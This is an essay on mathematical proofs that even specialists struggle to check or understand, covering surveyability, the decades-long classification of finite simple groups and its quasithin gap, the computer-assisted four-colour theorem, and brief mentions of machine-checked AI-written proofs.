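# Mathematics that even specialists cannot share: enormous proofs, the abc dispute and proofs written by AI

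## What a proof is for, and how sharing one can fail

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and reaches a new one by steps that allow no exceptions. A proved statement is called a theorem, and one that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved is called a conjecture. Evidence short of a proof does not turn a conjecture into a theorem, however much of it there is. For example, someone who has checked that every even number from 4 up to a few billion is the sum of two primes has good reason to believe the same of all larger even numbers, but has not proved it even for the next one.

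A competent reader can in principle repeat an entire proof by reading it, whereas someone who reads about an experiment has to trust that it was really run. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have met a growing number of important proofs that readers cannot repeat this way in practice. Some run to thousands of pages. Others rest on calculations that nobody could redo by hand, or on a theory that few specialists claim to understand. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that computers have checked but people cannot yet explain.

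### Proofs for journals and proofs for machines

Most proofs reach the public through a journal. An editor sends the manuscript to a referee, another specialist, who judges whether it is correct and worth printing. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and found that a paper often has only one referee. Referees seldom read line by line. They concentrate on the steps they know must be difficult and on anything that looks suspicious. They rarely find outright mistakes. More often they find a gap, a passage they cannot follow. The author can often fill it, but occasionally withdraws the paper instead. The editors did not think that refereeing guarantees correctness, but they expected other mathematicians to find the errors in important papers eventually.

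Some gaps are deliberate. Mathematicians writing for journals leave out whatever their readers can supply for themselves, because a proof with every step spelled out would be too long to take in. A formal proof includes every detail, written in a logical language with a fixed list of permitted steps, so that a machine can check each one. Formalization means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs in such a language.

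In practice they do this with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs and helps to write them, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. The user states a theorem and indicates the main steps, and the program searches for the small inferences in between. A small component called the kernel then accepts or rejects every inference. The rest of the program may be large and full of bugs, but nothing counts as proved until the kernel has accepted it. To trust that a million-line proof is valid, a reader therefore needs to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the machine that runs the kernel. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to read that statement.

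### One fact with two proofs

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Thirty-one dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cannot cover them. A domino covers one white square and one black wherever it is placed, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

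This argument can be formalized without much trouble. Paulson (1996), in *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, did so in Isabelle in under 24 working hours, with 17 theorems and a script of just over 200 lines. Black and white are not defined in Isabelle, so Paulson numbered the rows and columns and called a square even or odd according to the sum of its two numbers. Proving that a domino has one square of each kind took a couple of hours by itself. The formalization also exposed an unstated assumption in the informal version, that the board is finite. On an infinite board, removing two squares need not make the numbers of even and odd squares unequal, just as there are as many even whole numbers as whole numbers altogether.

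The other way to settle the question is to try every arrangement of dominoes. On a four-by-four board, we can do this by hand. If 12 means the square in row 1, column 2, then the two missing corners are 11 and 44. Some domino must cover 12, and it lies either across or down.

- Across, it covers 12 and 13. Then 14 can only pair with 24, 34 with 33, 43 with 42, 41 with 31, and 21 with 22. That leaves 23 and 32, which do not touch.
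- Down, it covers 12 and 22. Then 21 can only pair with 31, 41 with 42, and 32 with 33, and 43 has no partner.

That proof is complete and correct for the small board. A reader who has followed it knows that the dominoes do not fit but has little idea why, and must start again for a board with six rows. The colouring argument covers every board with even sides at once, whichever two squares of the same colour are removed.

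Larger boards allow many more choices, and the search soon becomes too long for computers as well. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) reports results for the puzzle from a 2018 competition for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all be true at once. The encoding has one variable for each possible domino placement and requires exactly one domino on each square. It doesn't include colours, so a solver would have to find the colouring argument by itself. No solver finished the two largest boards, the larger of which was 20 × 20, within the limit of 5,000 seconds. Most such solvers rely on resolution, a rule that combines two conditions into a third. Any resolution proof for this encoding must grow exponentially with the size of the board, so faster hardware would have helped only with slightly larger boards.

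Heule and his co-authors got round this with an argument that doesn't use colour. If two horizontal dominoes are stacked one directly above the other, two vertical ones would cover the same four squares, so a search can skip the horizontal arrangement and still find a solution if one exists. A similar swap rules out a horizontal domino directly above two vertical ones. With both patterns excluded, an ordinary solver handles the remaining cases easily. For a 50 × 50 board, the proof took a second to produce and has 91,665 steps, or nearly 19 million after translation into a format that a verified checker accepts.

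More recently, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports a solver specialized for this puzzle that settled all five test cases, where the baseline settled two. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) reports proofs that use added lemmas and stay below a million clauses for boards up to 318 × 318. From 380 × 380 onwards, these proofs are shorter than the statement of the problem. The length of a machine proof therefore depends heavily on which steps its language allows. Paulson's script and the 19 million steps have both passed a mechanical check, but only Paulson's script contains an idea that a child could repeat, so formality does not by itself make a proof opaque.

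### Surveying, transferring and trusting

A proof is surveyable if a person can read it through and check it in full. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko brought the word into the debate in 1979, when he objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable. Paul Teller answered that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader, since nobody rejects a proof because students find it hard. The chessboard search partly supports Teller, because a person can check it in full on the 4 × 4 board but not on the 20 × 20 one, although the logic is the same.

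Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, drew the line at transferability instead. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will be convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to trust whoever wrote them. Easwaran wanted to answer another philosopher, Don Fallis, who had asked why mathematicians accept enormous proofs that almost certainly contain slips but reject probabilistic proofs, whose chance of error can be made as small as anyone likes.

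The standard example is a test for whether a large number *n* is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If *n* is prime, it passes every time, but if it is composite, it fails for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers. A composite number passes *k* random picks with probability at most 1/4<sup>*k*</sup>, which for fifteen picks is less than one in a billion. If *n* passes all fifteen, the tester has excellent grounds for believing that it is prime, at least if they had no strong reason to doubt it beforehand.

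Even if the tester publishes the fifteen numbers, the reader has to take the tester's word that they were picked at random. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite *n* fail to reveal that it is composite, so the tester could have searched for fifteen of those, and the list would look no different. By contrast, a reader may take most of a very long deductive proof on trust but can check any step, so no particular step requires trust. Easwaran considers computer proofs borderline because the reader can run the same program and inspect any part of its reasoning, but still relies on a machine for the rest.

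Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disputes this and holds that randomized arguments also transfer under any suitable definition. The obvious reason to think so is that a doubtful reader can rerun the test with fresh random numbers. Easwaran had considered that reply, and in his view the reader then has new evidence rather than the author's argument, much as a second laboratory does after repeating an experiment. It is unclear how much this difference matters. Easwaran claims only to describe what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they ought to require transferability.

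Transferability is meant to avoid testimony, the acceptance of a result because a trusted person or machine reports it. Mathematicians depend on testimony much more than this ideal suggests. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, point out that many mathematicians use published theorems without checking their proofs, so a new result is only as reliable as the refereeing of the papers it cites, and of the papers those cite. They quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem by Frederick Almgren, which has a 1,728-page preprint. Hales thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing it.

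### Thurston on understanding

The discussion so far treats a proof as a way to become certain. William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, thought certainty was the smaller part of what mathematicians want. He wrote this in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), a reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had described his best-known work as a "grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending himself.

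In his essay, Thurston replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He observed that beginners with a computer may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. He saw the quarrel over the four-colour theorem in the same way, since people hardly doubted the result but wanted to understand it.

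Within a subfield, he writes, one person can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and as a paper it fills 15 or 20 pages that a specialist needs hours or days to read. Face to face, people draw and gesture, and the listener can stop the speaker at the hard part. On paper, the writer translates ideas into symbols and the reader tries to translate them back. Communication mostly fails outside the subfield, he adds, and much of the audience at an average general lecture may be lost within five minutes.

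Thurston saw both outcomes in his own career. Early on he proved a run of strong theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up tersely, assuming a background few people shared. Within a couple of years others were leaving the field. Later he proved a large part of his geometrization conjecture, on the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, by methods that were foreign to most topologists. As he put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts; with others it was the reverse. So he spent years teaching the background, and sent notes to a mailing list that reached about 1,200 people. Seminars reported spending three weeks on a single section. Many people eventually learned to think as he did, which he believed they had wanted more than the proof.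 Meanwhile they had been quick to cite the theorem, partly because they believed him, and relying on his testimony worked.

Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. The warning is fair, since Thurston's essay is largely a memoir and draws its theory from his own experience. One of his examples, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has aged awkwardly. Experts had come to believe the proof from its leading ideas long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the ideas, but that version had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. Thurston also called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he expected useful interactive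 programs before many years had passed. Formal proofs are now within reach, but whether they matter to understanding is still disputed.

### Four kinds of failure

A proof can be too long for one person to follow. The classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills around 10,000 pages, and Easwaran notes that no single person has been able to follow all of it. Specialists can check any part by studying it, so nobody has to take a particular page on testimony, but everyone has to rely on testimony for the parts they haven't checked.

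A proof can contain too much computation for a reader to follow. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, was proved with the help of a computer program. A reader may understand what the program does and why its success would prove the theorem, but still be unable to go through all the steps it carried out.

A proof can also be hard to share because its concepts are unfamiliar. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about adding whole numbers, uses a theory of his own that few other experts say they grasp. Transferability is harder to judge here, because a defender can always reply that anyone still unconvinced is not yet a relevant expert. Thurston's geometry was once nearly as foreign to its audience, and years of teaching changed that. But to outsiders, a deep theory that nobody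 has managed to teach can look much like a mistaken one, possibly for a long time.

A computer may have checked every step of a proof that no one can explain, as with some of the AI-written proofs of 2026. The check removes nearly all doubt about the formal statement, but it gives nobody an idea to use elsewhere. People can sometimes recover such an idea afterwards. Heule and colleagues found their domino exchanges while reading proofs that a solver had generated, when they noticed that a few conditions were oddly short.

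## A proof by a hundred authors: classifying the finite simple groups, 1954–2004

The classification of the finite simple groups is the standard example of a proof too long for one reader. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, counts more than 100 mathematicians who worked on it over more than 30 years, in 300 to 500 articles. They announced it as complete in the early 1980s, and others began to build on it. One of the hardest steps then turned out to be unfinished. Two mathematicians completed that step in 2004, in 1,221 pages.

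### Groups and their simple pieces

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, since any of its six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each has an opposite among the 24 that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection of operations with these properties a group, and every group includes an operation that does nothing.

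Some of the 24 rotations of the cube form smaller groups, called subgroups. One consists of the quarter-turn about the vertical axis and its repeats, which make four rotations, counting doing nothing. Another consists of doing nothing and the half-turns about the three axes through the centres of opposite faces. A subgroup is normal if doing any rotation of the cube, then one from the subgroup, then undoing the first always amounts to a rotation in the subgroup. Tipping the cube onto its side, giving it a quarter-turn about the vertical axis and tipping it back amounts to a quarter-turn about a horizontal axis, so the first subgroup is not normal. The second is normal because rotating the cube can only rearrange the three axes of its half-turns.

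A normal subgroup lets us split a group into two smaller ones. If we treat two rotations of the cube as the same whenever they differ only by one of the half-turns, the 24 rotations reduce to six, one for each way to rearrange the three axes. This group of six splits again, as does the subgroup of four, leaving pieces of size 2, 2, 2 and 3. A group is simple if it cannot split, because its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the one whose only element does nothing. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, every way of splitting a finite group ends in the same simple pieces, much as every way of factorizing 24 ends in 2, 2, 2 and 3.

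The analogy with prime numbers is limited because the same simple groups can combine to form many different groups. Solomon (2018), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, mentions billions of groups with 1,024 elements, all made from ten copies of the two-element group. A list of the simple groups therefore doesn't provide a list of all finite groups. It is still extremely useful, as Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, explained in a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*. Group theorists reduce a problem to a question about simple groups, then use what they know about each group on the list, which works only if the list is complete. Aschbacher wrote that they had used this method to solve virtually all the major problems about finite groups that were open before 1980.

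According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is of one of four kinds:

- **Cyclic groups of prime order**, such as the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides.
- **Alternating groups** on at least five objects. These contain the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Five objects have 60 of them, and they form the smallest simple group that isn't cyclic.
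- **Groups of Lie type**, in sixteen infinite families. Typical examples consist of square matrices whose entries come from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.
- **The 26 sporadic groups**, which fit into no family. The smallest has 7,920 elements and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup>.

Émile Mathieu found five of the sporadic groups in the nineteenth century. Nobody found another until 1965, and then 21 were found in about ten years. In an interview (Zierler, 2021, *Michael Aschbacher*), Aschbacher described how this usually happened. Someone working on another problem would reach a case they could not rule out, and would work out what properties a group of that kind must have. Once enough of these properties were consistent with one another, mathematicians counted the group as discovered,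 though they still had to prove that it existed and was unique. For example, Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted the Monster in 1973, but Griess constructed it only in 1980. Because groups were discovered this way, a few years without a new one could not show that all of them had been found.

### Recognizing a group from its involutions

To prove the list complete, mathematicians had to start with a group they knew only to be finite and simple, and show that it must be on the list. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, Richard Brauer proposed a way to start. He wanted to identify simple groups from the centralizers of their involutions. An involution is an element of order two, an operation that undoes itself, such as a half-turn. Its centralizer consists of all the operations in the group that commute with it, which means that the order of the two makes no difference.

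In the alternating group on five objects, an involution swaps two pairs and leaves the fifth alone. Only four of the group's 60 operations commute with it, and these form its centralizer. No other simple group has an involution whose centralizer has four elements, so finding one in an unknown simple group identifies the group.

Brauer and K. A. Fowler proved in 1955 that a centralizer always narrows the possibilities to a finite number. For any *n*, only finitely many simple groups contain an involution whose centralizer has *n* elements. Most of the proof is counting:

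1. Suppose the group has *g* elements. The involution then has *g*/*n* conjugates, which are the elements we get from it by doing some operation, then the involution, then undoing the operation.
2. Multiply these conjugates in pairs. That gives *g*²/*n*² products but only *g* possible results, so some element *x*, other than doing nothing, must come up about *g*/*n*² times.
3. The first factor in each of those products turns *x* into its inverse. From this it follows that about *g*/*n*² elements, at least, commute with *x*.
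4. The elements that commute with *x* form a subgroup, and about *n*² shifted copies of it, at most, fill the whole group. The group permutes these copies. Because it is simple, no two of its elements permute them in the same way, so *g* is at most about (*n*²)!, the number of ways to arrange *n*² things.

The bound is far too large to use directly. For *n* = 4 it allows about 20 trillion elements, while the true answer is 60. But it meant that Brauer's question had a finite answer in every case, and mathematicians could look for sharper arguments one centralizer at a time.

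None of this helps with a simple group that has no involutions. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that a simple group with an odd number of elements must be cyclic. Every non-cyclic simple group therefore has an even number of elements and, by an old theorem of Cauchy's, contains an involution. The proof takes 255 pages. Feit and Thompson had worked on it intensively during a special year on group theory in Chicago in 1960–61, which brought together many of the mathematicians who later worked on the classification.

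Brauer's approach also led to new groups. Zvonimir Janko studied the case where the centralizer combines the two-element group with the alternating group on five objects, and found the first new sporadic group in nearly a century.

### Four boxes and a plan

The classification as a whole is a proof by contradiction. Mathematicians suppose that some simple groups are missing from the list and consider the smallest of them. Any simple group inside it must already be on the list, which limits what the missing group's centralizers can look like. They then have to show that in every case the missing group is on the list after all.

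Solomon describes the cases as a box divided into four: small odd, large odd, small even and large even. The words come from groups of matrices, where "odd" and "even" refer to the number of elements in the field the matrix entries come from, and "small" and "large" refer to the size of the matrices. Group theorists could not assume that the unknown group consisted of matrices, so they had to define all four words in other terms.

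The odd case shows how a centralizer can help identify a group. In a group of four-by-four matrices, one involution keeps the first two coordinates and reverses the sign of the other two. A matrix commutes with this involution only if it keeps the two pairs of coordinates separate. The centralizer is therefore built from two smaller matrix groups of the same type, one for each pair. A mathematician who finds a centralizer like this in an unknown group has a good idea of what the whole group is.

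The even case involves fields in which 1 + 1 = 0, so reversing a sign changes nothing. The involutions are of a different kind, and their centralizers contain no such blocks. Group theorists therefore use elements of odd prime order, such as order 3, which break the matrices into blocks. But the group must be large enough to contain plenty of these elements.

Quasithin groups are the groups of even type that are too small for this. The exact definition uses 2-local subgroups, each of which consists of the elements that preserve some subgroup whose size is a power of two, in the sense of the test for normality. A group of even type is quasithin if none of its 2-local subgroups contains three independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order. Neither the involutions nor the elements of odd order provide enough information to classify these groups, so they needed methods of their own.

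Daniel Gorenstein came closest to running the project. In 1971 he proposed a 16-step plan, and he encouraged individual mathematicians to take on particular problems. But the project had no central office and no complete list of its papers. Aschbacher took on several of the hardest parts. In a 115-page paper from 1977 he characterized the groups of Lie type over odd fields, and in two later papers he classified the even groups just above quasithin size. He and Helmut Bender also dealt with some awkward groups in which a single subgroup contains nearly all of the 2-local ones.

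Papers of this length were common in the field. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell list a paper of more than 460 pages by Gorenstein and Koichiro Harada, one of about 260 pages by Jonathan Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein, and a six-part series by Thompson totalling 410 pages. Even specialists struggled to follow them. Paul Fong, who reviewed the paper by Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein for *Mathematical Reviews*, admitted he had neither read nor followed all of the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter. When an interviewer asked about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

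### The quasithin gap

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (1978), Gorenstein told the International Congress in Helsinki that the proof was nearly finished. He conceded that mathematicians do not normally announce theorems as "almost proved", but he expected the final proof to cover at least 5,000 pages, of which perhaps 80% already existed in print or preprint. Aschbacher soon reported in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that the work was complete. He wrote that it was finished "sometime during the summer of 1980" and that, as far as he could reconstruct, Solomon had supplied the last piece. At least another thousand pages had yet to appear. Gorenstein gave the completion date as August 1980 in a draft of his own book and changed it to February 1981 in the published version.

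Geoffrey Mason, who was responsible for the quasithin groups, announced around 1980 that he had classified them, but he never published the proof. According to Aschbacher's *Quasithin Groups* (1998), a few people had copies of a large manuscript, but Mason had sent it out slowly, a section at a time, and they realized only years later that it was incomplete. It stopped before the end of the problem, and Aschbacher, who had read it only superficially, thought that lemmas were missing even from the part it covered. By then Mason was working on moonshine, a connection between the Monster and number theory, and had no interest in finishing the proof.

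Aschbacher told Zierler that the announcement had partly reflected Gorenstein's trust that a good mathematician working on a problem would solve it. Aschbacher recalled that the wider mathematical world learned of the gap in perhaps 1990. In the meantime, many papers had used the theorem. Kantor (1985), in *Some consequences of the classification of finite simple groups*, was careful to describe the results he surveyed as obtained by "assuming" the classification, though he may not have known that its proof was still incomplete.

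Aschbacher first tried to save the manuscript by writing a treatment that assumed Mason's stated results and finished the problem from there. In January 1996, he and Stephen Smith started a new, more general proof, as they explain in a progress report also called *Quasithin Groups* (1998). In 2001 Solomon wrote that the proof would probably appear that year or the next, and the number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to scold him, arguing that you can never say a theorem will be proved until it has been. The two volumes of *The Classification of Quasithin Groups* came out in 2004 and left the list of simple groups unchanged.

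### Writing the proof down again

Gorenstein saw early that the published proof was in poor shape. He and Richard Lyons decided to write a complete new version in one place, and Solomon joined them in 1982. Solomon recalls that the original was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited others that never appeared. Gorenstein estimated its length at 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 1980, and by 1994 he, Lyons and Solomon had raised the estimate to 10,000 to 15,000. The uncertainty suggests that even they were not sure which papers made up the proof.

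The new version, usually called the second-generation proof, starts from a short, explicit list of background results. The proof cannot use the classification itself or anything that depends on it, which can be frustrating. Solomon gives an example of a statement that would help with one of the remaining cases and follows from a known theorem. But that theorem's proof uses the classification, so relying on it here would be circular.

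Gorenstein died in 1992. Six volumes of the series appeared between 1994 and 2005, and two more in 2018. Solomon hoped that year to finish all twelve by 2023, but ten had appeared by then. The series cites Aschbacher and Smith's work for the quasithin case and doesn't replace that work.

The authors were also trying to finish before they retired. Gorenstein had warned in 1983 that the proof might "gradually become lost to the living world of mathematics". More than thirty years later, Smith told Stephen Ornes of Scientific American, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Ornes's 2015 article describes Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the proof in depth. She became a co-author of the later volumes.

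### Could the proof be uninvented?

Steingart calls this danger "uninvention", a term she took from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They had argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on practical knowledge that nobody writes down, so the weapons could in effect be uninvented if all the designers left. Group theorists also relied heavily on what they told one another in person. They exchanged graduate students and passed preprints around a small circle, and Steingart found that outsiders struggled to contribute. Group theorists also judged long papers partly by the author's reputation. If the people with this shared knowledge died or retired, the papers would survive, but perhaps nobody could explain how they fitted together or repair the mistakes in them.

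The proof contained many mistakes. Walter in particular was notorious for what group theorists called local errors, which an expert could fix with known methods and which didn't affect the result. Steingart argues that the community in effect changed its standard of proof to allow for them. That standard makes the proof depend on living experts, since an error is only local if someone knows how to fix it.

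The quasithin gap is not quite a case of uninvention, because there had never been a complete proof to lose, but it supports Steingart's point about trust. The step counted as done because Mason had announced it and Gorenstein had confidence in him. The episode also gives some idea of how much work it takes to recover such a proof. Aschbacher thought Mason could have turned the manuscript into a proof with enough work, but without Mason's help it seemed better to start again. That took two of the most experienced people in the field about eight years. They could do it because the expertise still existed in the 1990s. It is much less clear who could do it in the 2030s, so I think the episode makes the worry about retirement more serious.

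### What a community can know

No individual has read the whole proof, so the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell ask whether the group theorists knew it collectively. They compare the sentence "NASA knows how to make a space shuttle". No engineer knows how to make all of it, but one knows the software, another knows the fuel, and together their knowledge covers the whole. Similarly, each contributor to the classification understood their own part, and a few people at the centre knew how the parts connected. On this account, the community knew the proof once Aschbacher and Smith finished in 2004. Surveyability and transferability can also belong to a community, whose members check different parts and convince one another.

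This sensibly implies that the community's knowledge in the 1980s did not add up to a proof, because nobody had a proof of the quasithin case. But its members believed that it did. Somebody has to go through all the parts to find out whether any are missing, and the division of labour had left nobody responsible for doing so.

Most group theorists trusted that they would have heard if something were wrong. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this coverage, a term they take from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. For instance, we know that two large countries are not at war partly because the news would have reached us. A group theorist reasoned this way in 2008 when asked about a rumour of new finite simple groups. In a message forwarded to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, they replied that they knew of none and added, "I expect someone would have told me."

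This reasoning is only as reliable as the checking behind it. For about a decade after 1980, most people heard nothing about a gap in the quasithin case, because few had the manuscript and those few had received it in instalments. A reader still waiting for the next section has no reason to report a gap. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists may have been justified in 1980 in believing that the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known it. They accept that coverage improves over time, provided that people reread the long papers and report what they find.

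Not everyone accepts that collective knowledge is good enough. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who complained that the proof available to outsiders still seemed to rely on papers citing others that were never published. They think his concerns are justified, but point out that anyone who insists that one person must be able to survey a proof has to deny that the classification is proved, and probably many other important theorems too.

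### Trusting a proof with errors in it

In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) accepted that nobody can write out an argument this long without error, and asked whether it is then really a proof. He argued that the theorem can still be trusted because any given error is very likely to be easy to fix. Feit had made a similar point in 1983, writing that most experts expected only minor errors, and none that would lead to new simple groups.

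The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a small risk adds up over many errors. If the proof contains 500 errors and each has a one in a thousand chance of being serious, the chance that at least one is serious is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. The quasithin gap was serious. Aschbacher acknowledged this in 2004, when he wrote that people had quickly closed most of the gaps found over the previous twenty years but that one had presented real difficulties.

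A serious gap in the proof need not make the theorem false, however, and the experts were more reliable about the theorem than about the proof. Gorenstein was confident that the list was complete because so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different directions, that he thought any further group would have shown up repeatedly. The quasithin case is some evidence for this, since 1,221 pages of new work on it added no groups to the list. But it is only one case, and the people involved were not always so sure. A reviewer of about 1980, quoted in MacTutor's *Michael Aschbacher's Books*, suggested that nobody would be too surprised if one or more groups were missing. Solomon recalled that when David Goldschmidt asked Thompson to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he had found a missing group, Thompson thought he would have no chance.

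When the quasithin volumes were finished, Aschbacher wrote that the classification could be regarded as a theorem "for the moment", a phrase Elwes also quotes in *An enormous theorem*. His caution was reasonable. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reported a complete check of the proof in Lean, which exposed a faulty argument for another major step, though the step itself turned out to be true.

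## The four-colour theorem and proofs that rest on computation, 1976–1997

A sufficiently patient person could read the whole classification, because people wrote every page of it, but most of the proof of the four-colour theorem is a calculation that nobody has ever done by hand. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each region must be in one piece, and regions that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that the question reached the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1852. It came from Francis Guthrie, a former student who had been colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

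### Kempe's mistake

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a much shorter proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. In modern terms, Kempe's argument replaces each region with a point, called a vertex, and joins two vertices with an edge if their regions share a border. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Adding edges never makes a graph easier to colour, so it is enough to consider graphs with as many edges as will fit without crossing. In these graphs, called triangulations, every face, including the outer one, is a triangle.

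Every triangulation has a vertex of degree five or less. The proof gives each vertex a charge of 6 minus its degree. For a triangulation with *V* vertices, *E* edges and *F* faces, Euler's formula gives *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Each face has three edges and each edge borders two faces, so *F* = 2*E*/3, and the formula becomes *E* = 3*V* − 6. Each edge adds to the degree of two vertices, so the degrees add up to 2*E*, or 6*V* − 12. The charges therefore add up to 6*V* − (6*V* − 12) = 12. Since this total is positive, some vertex has a positive charge, which means a degree of five or less. For example, an octahedron has six vertices of degree 4 with a charge of 2 each, and an icosahedron has twelve of degree 5 with a charge of 1 each.

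Suppose that some triangulations need five colours, and take the smallest one. Removing a vertex *v* of degree five or less leaves a smaller graph, so four colours are enough for it. The task is then to put *v* back without using a fifth colour.

- **Three neighbours.** They use at most three colours, so *v* can have the fourth.
- **Four neighbours**, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Start at the red one and collect every red or green vertex that a path of red and green vertices connects to it. This is a Kempe chain. If it misses the green neighbour, swap red and green throughout the chain, which frees red for *v*. If it reaches the green neighbour, the chain and *v* together form a loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow on the other. The blue–yellow chain from the blue neighbour cannot cross the loop, so swapping that chain frees blue.
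- **Five neighbours**, coloured red, blue, yellow, green and blue. If red chains connect the red neighbour to both the yellow and the green one, there are two loops. Kempe used them to swap two chains at once, blue–green from one blue neighbour and blue–yellow from the other. Neither blue neighbour is then blue, and *v* can be.

Each of the last two swaps is fine by itself. But the two loops can cross at a red vertex, and then the chains they are supposed to keep apart may touch. If a green vertex in one chain is next to a yellow vertex in the other, the swaps turn both blue. Heawood produced a map on which this happens. He also showed that Kempe's method proves that five colours are enough.

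Kempe's flawed argument takes about a page. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes it as convincing and ingenious, and every later proof has used ideas from it. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* reports that a second, independent proof followed a year later and was also wrong. Both proofs were surveyable, meaning that a reader could check every step, but nobody found the mistakes for eleven years.

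### An unavoidable set of reducible configurations

Kempe's argument fails only for a vertex of degree five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of configurations, which are small clusters of vertices with specified degrees. They had to prove that the list is unavoidable, meaning that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration from it. They also had to prove that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. Together, these results imply that no counterexample exists.

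To find unavoidable sets they used discharging, a technique due to Heinrich Heesch. A smallest counterexample has no vertex of degree below five, so vertices of degree 5 have a charge of 1, those of degree 6 have none, and the rest are negative. Moving charge from one vertex to another leaves the total at 12. A simple rule is that each vertex of degree 5 gives one fifth of a unit to every neighbour of degree 7 or more. Suppose that no vertex of degree 5 is next to another vertex of degree 5 or to one of degree 6. Then:

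1. A vertex of degree 5 has five neighbours of degree 7 or more, gives away its whole unit and ends with 0.
2. A vertex of degree 6 still has 0.
3. A vertex of degree 7 starts with −1. Its neighbours form a ring of seven, and no two vertices of degree 5 are adjacent, so at most three of the seven have degree 5. It ends with at most −1 + 3/5, which is negative. Vertices of higher degree end up further below zero.

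The total would then be zero or less, but it is 12. So some vertex of degree 5 must have a neighbour of degree 5 or 6, and these two pairs can replace the single vertex on the list. Neither pair is reducible either, so Appel and Haken needed larger configurations and more complicated rules. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) puts the number of rules at 487.

The computer checked reducibility. A ring of vertices surrounds each configuration. If a smallest counterexample contained the configuration, we could remove the configuration and four-colour the rest, including the ring. If that colouring extends inwards, the counterexample has a four-colouring after all. If it does not, we can try swapping colours along Kempe chains outside the ring. We don't know what lies outside the ring, but chains cannot cross, which limits how they can connect the ring vertices.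 A configuration is D-reducible if, for every colouring of its ring and every possible pattern of chains, some series of swaps leads to a colouring that extends inwards.

A vertex of degree 4 is surrounded by a ring of four vertices, which has only four colourings if we ignore the names of the colours. Three of them leave a colour for the middle vertex, and the fourth needs Kempe's swap. A ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings. Steinberger (2009) notes in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* that this was the largest ring size Appel and Haken allowed. About a third of their configurations were not D-reducible, so for these they used another method, which replaces the configuration with something smaller and converts a colouring of the new map into one of the old.

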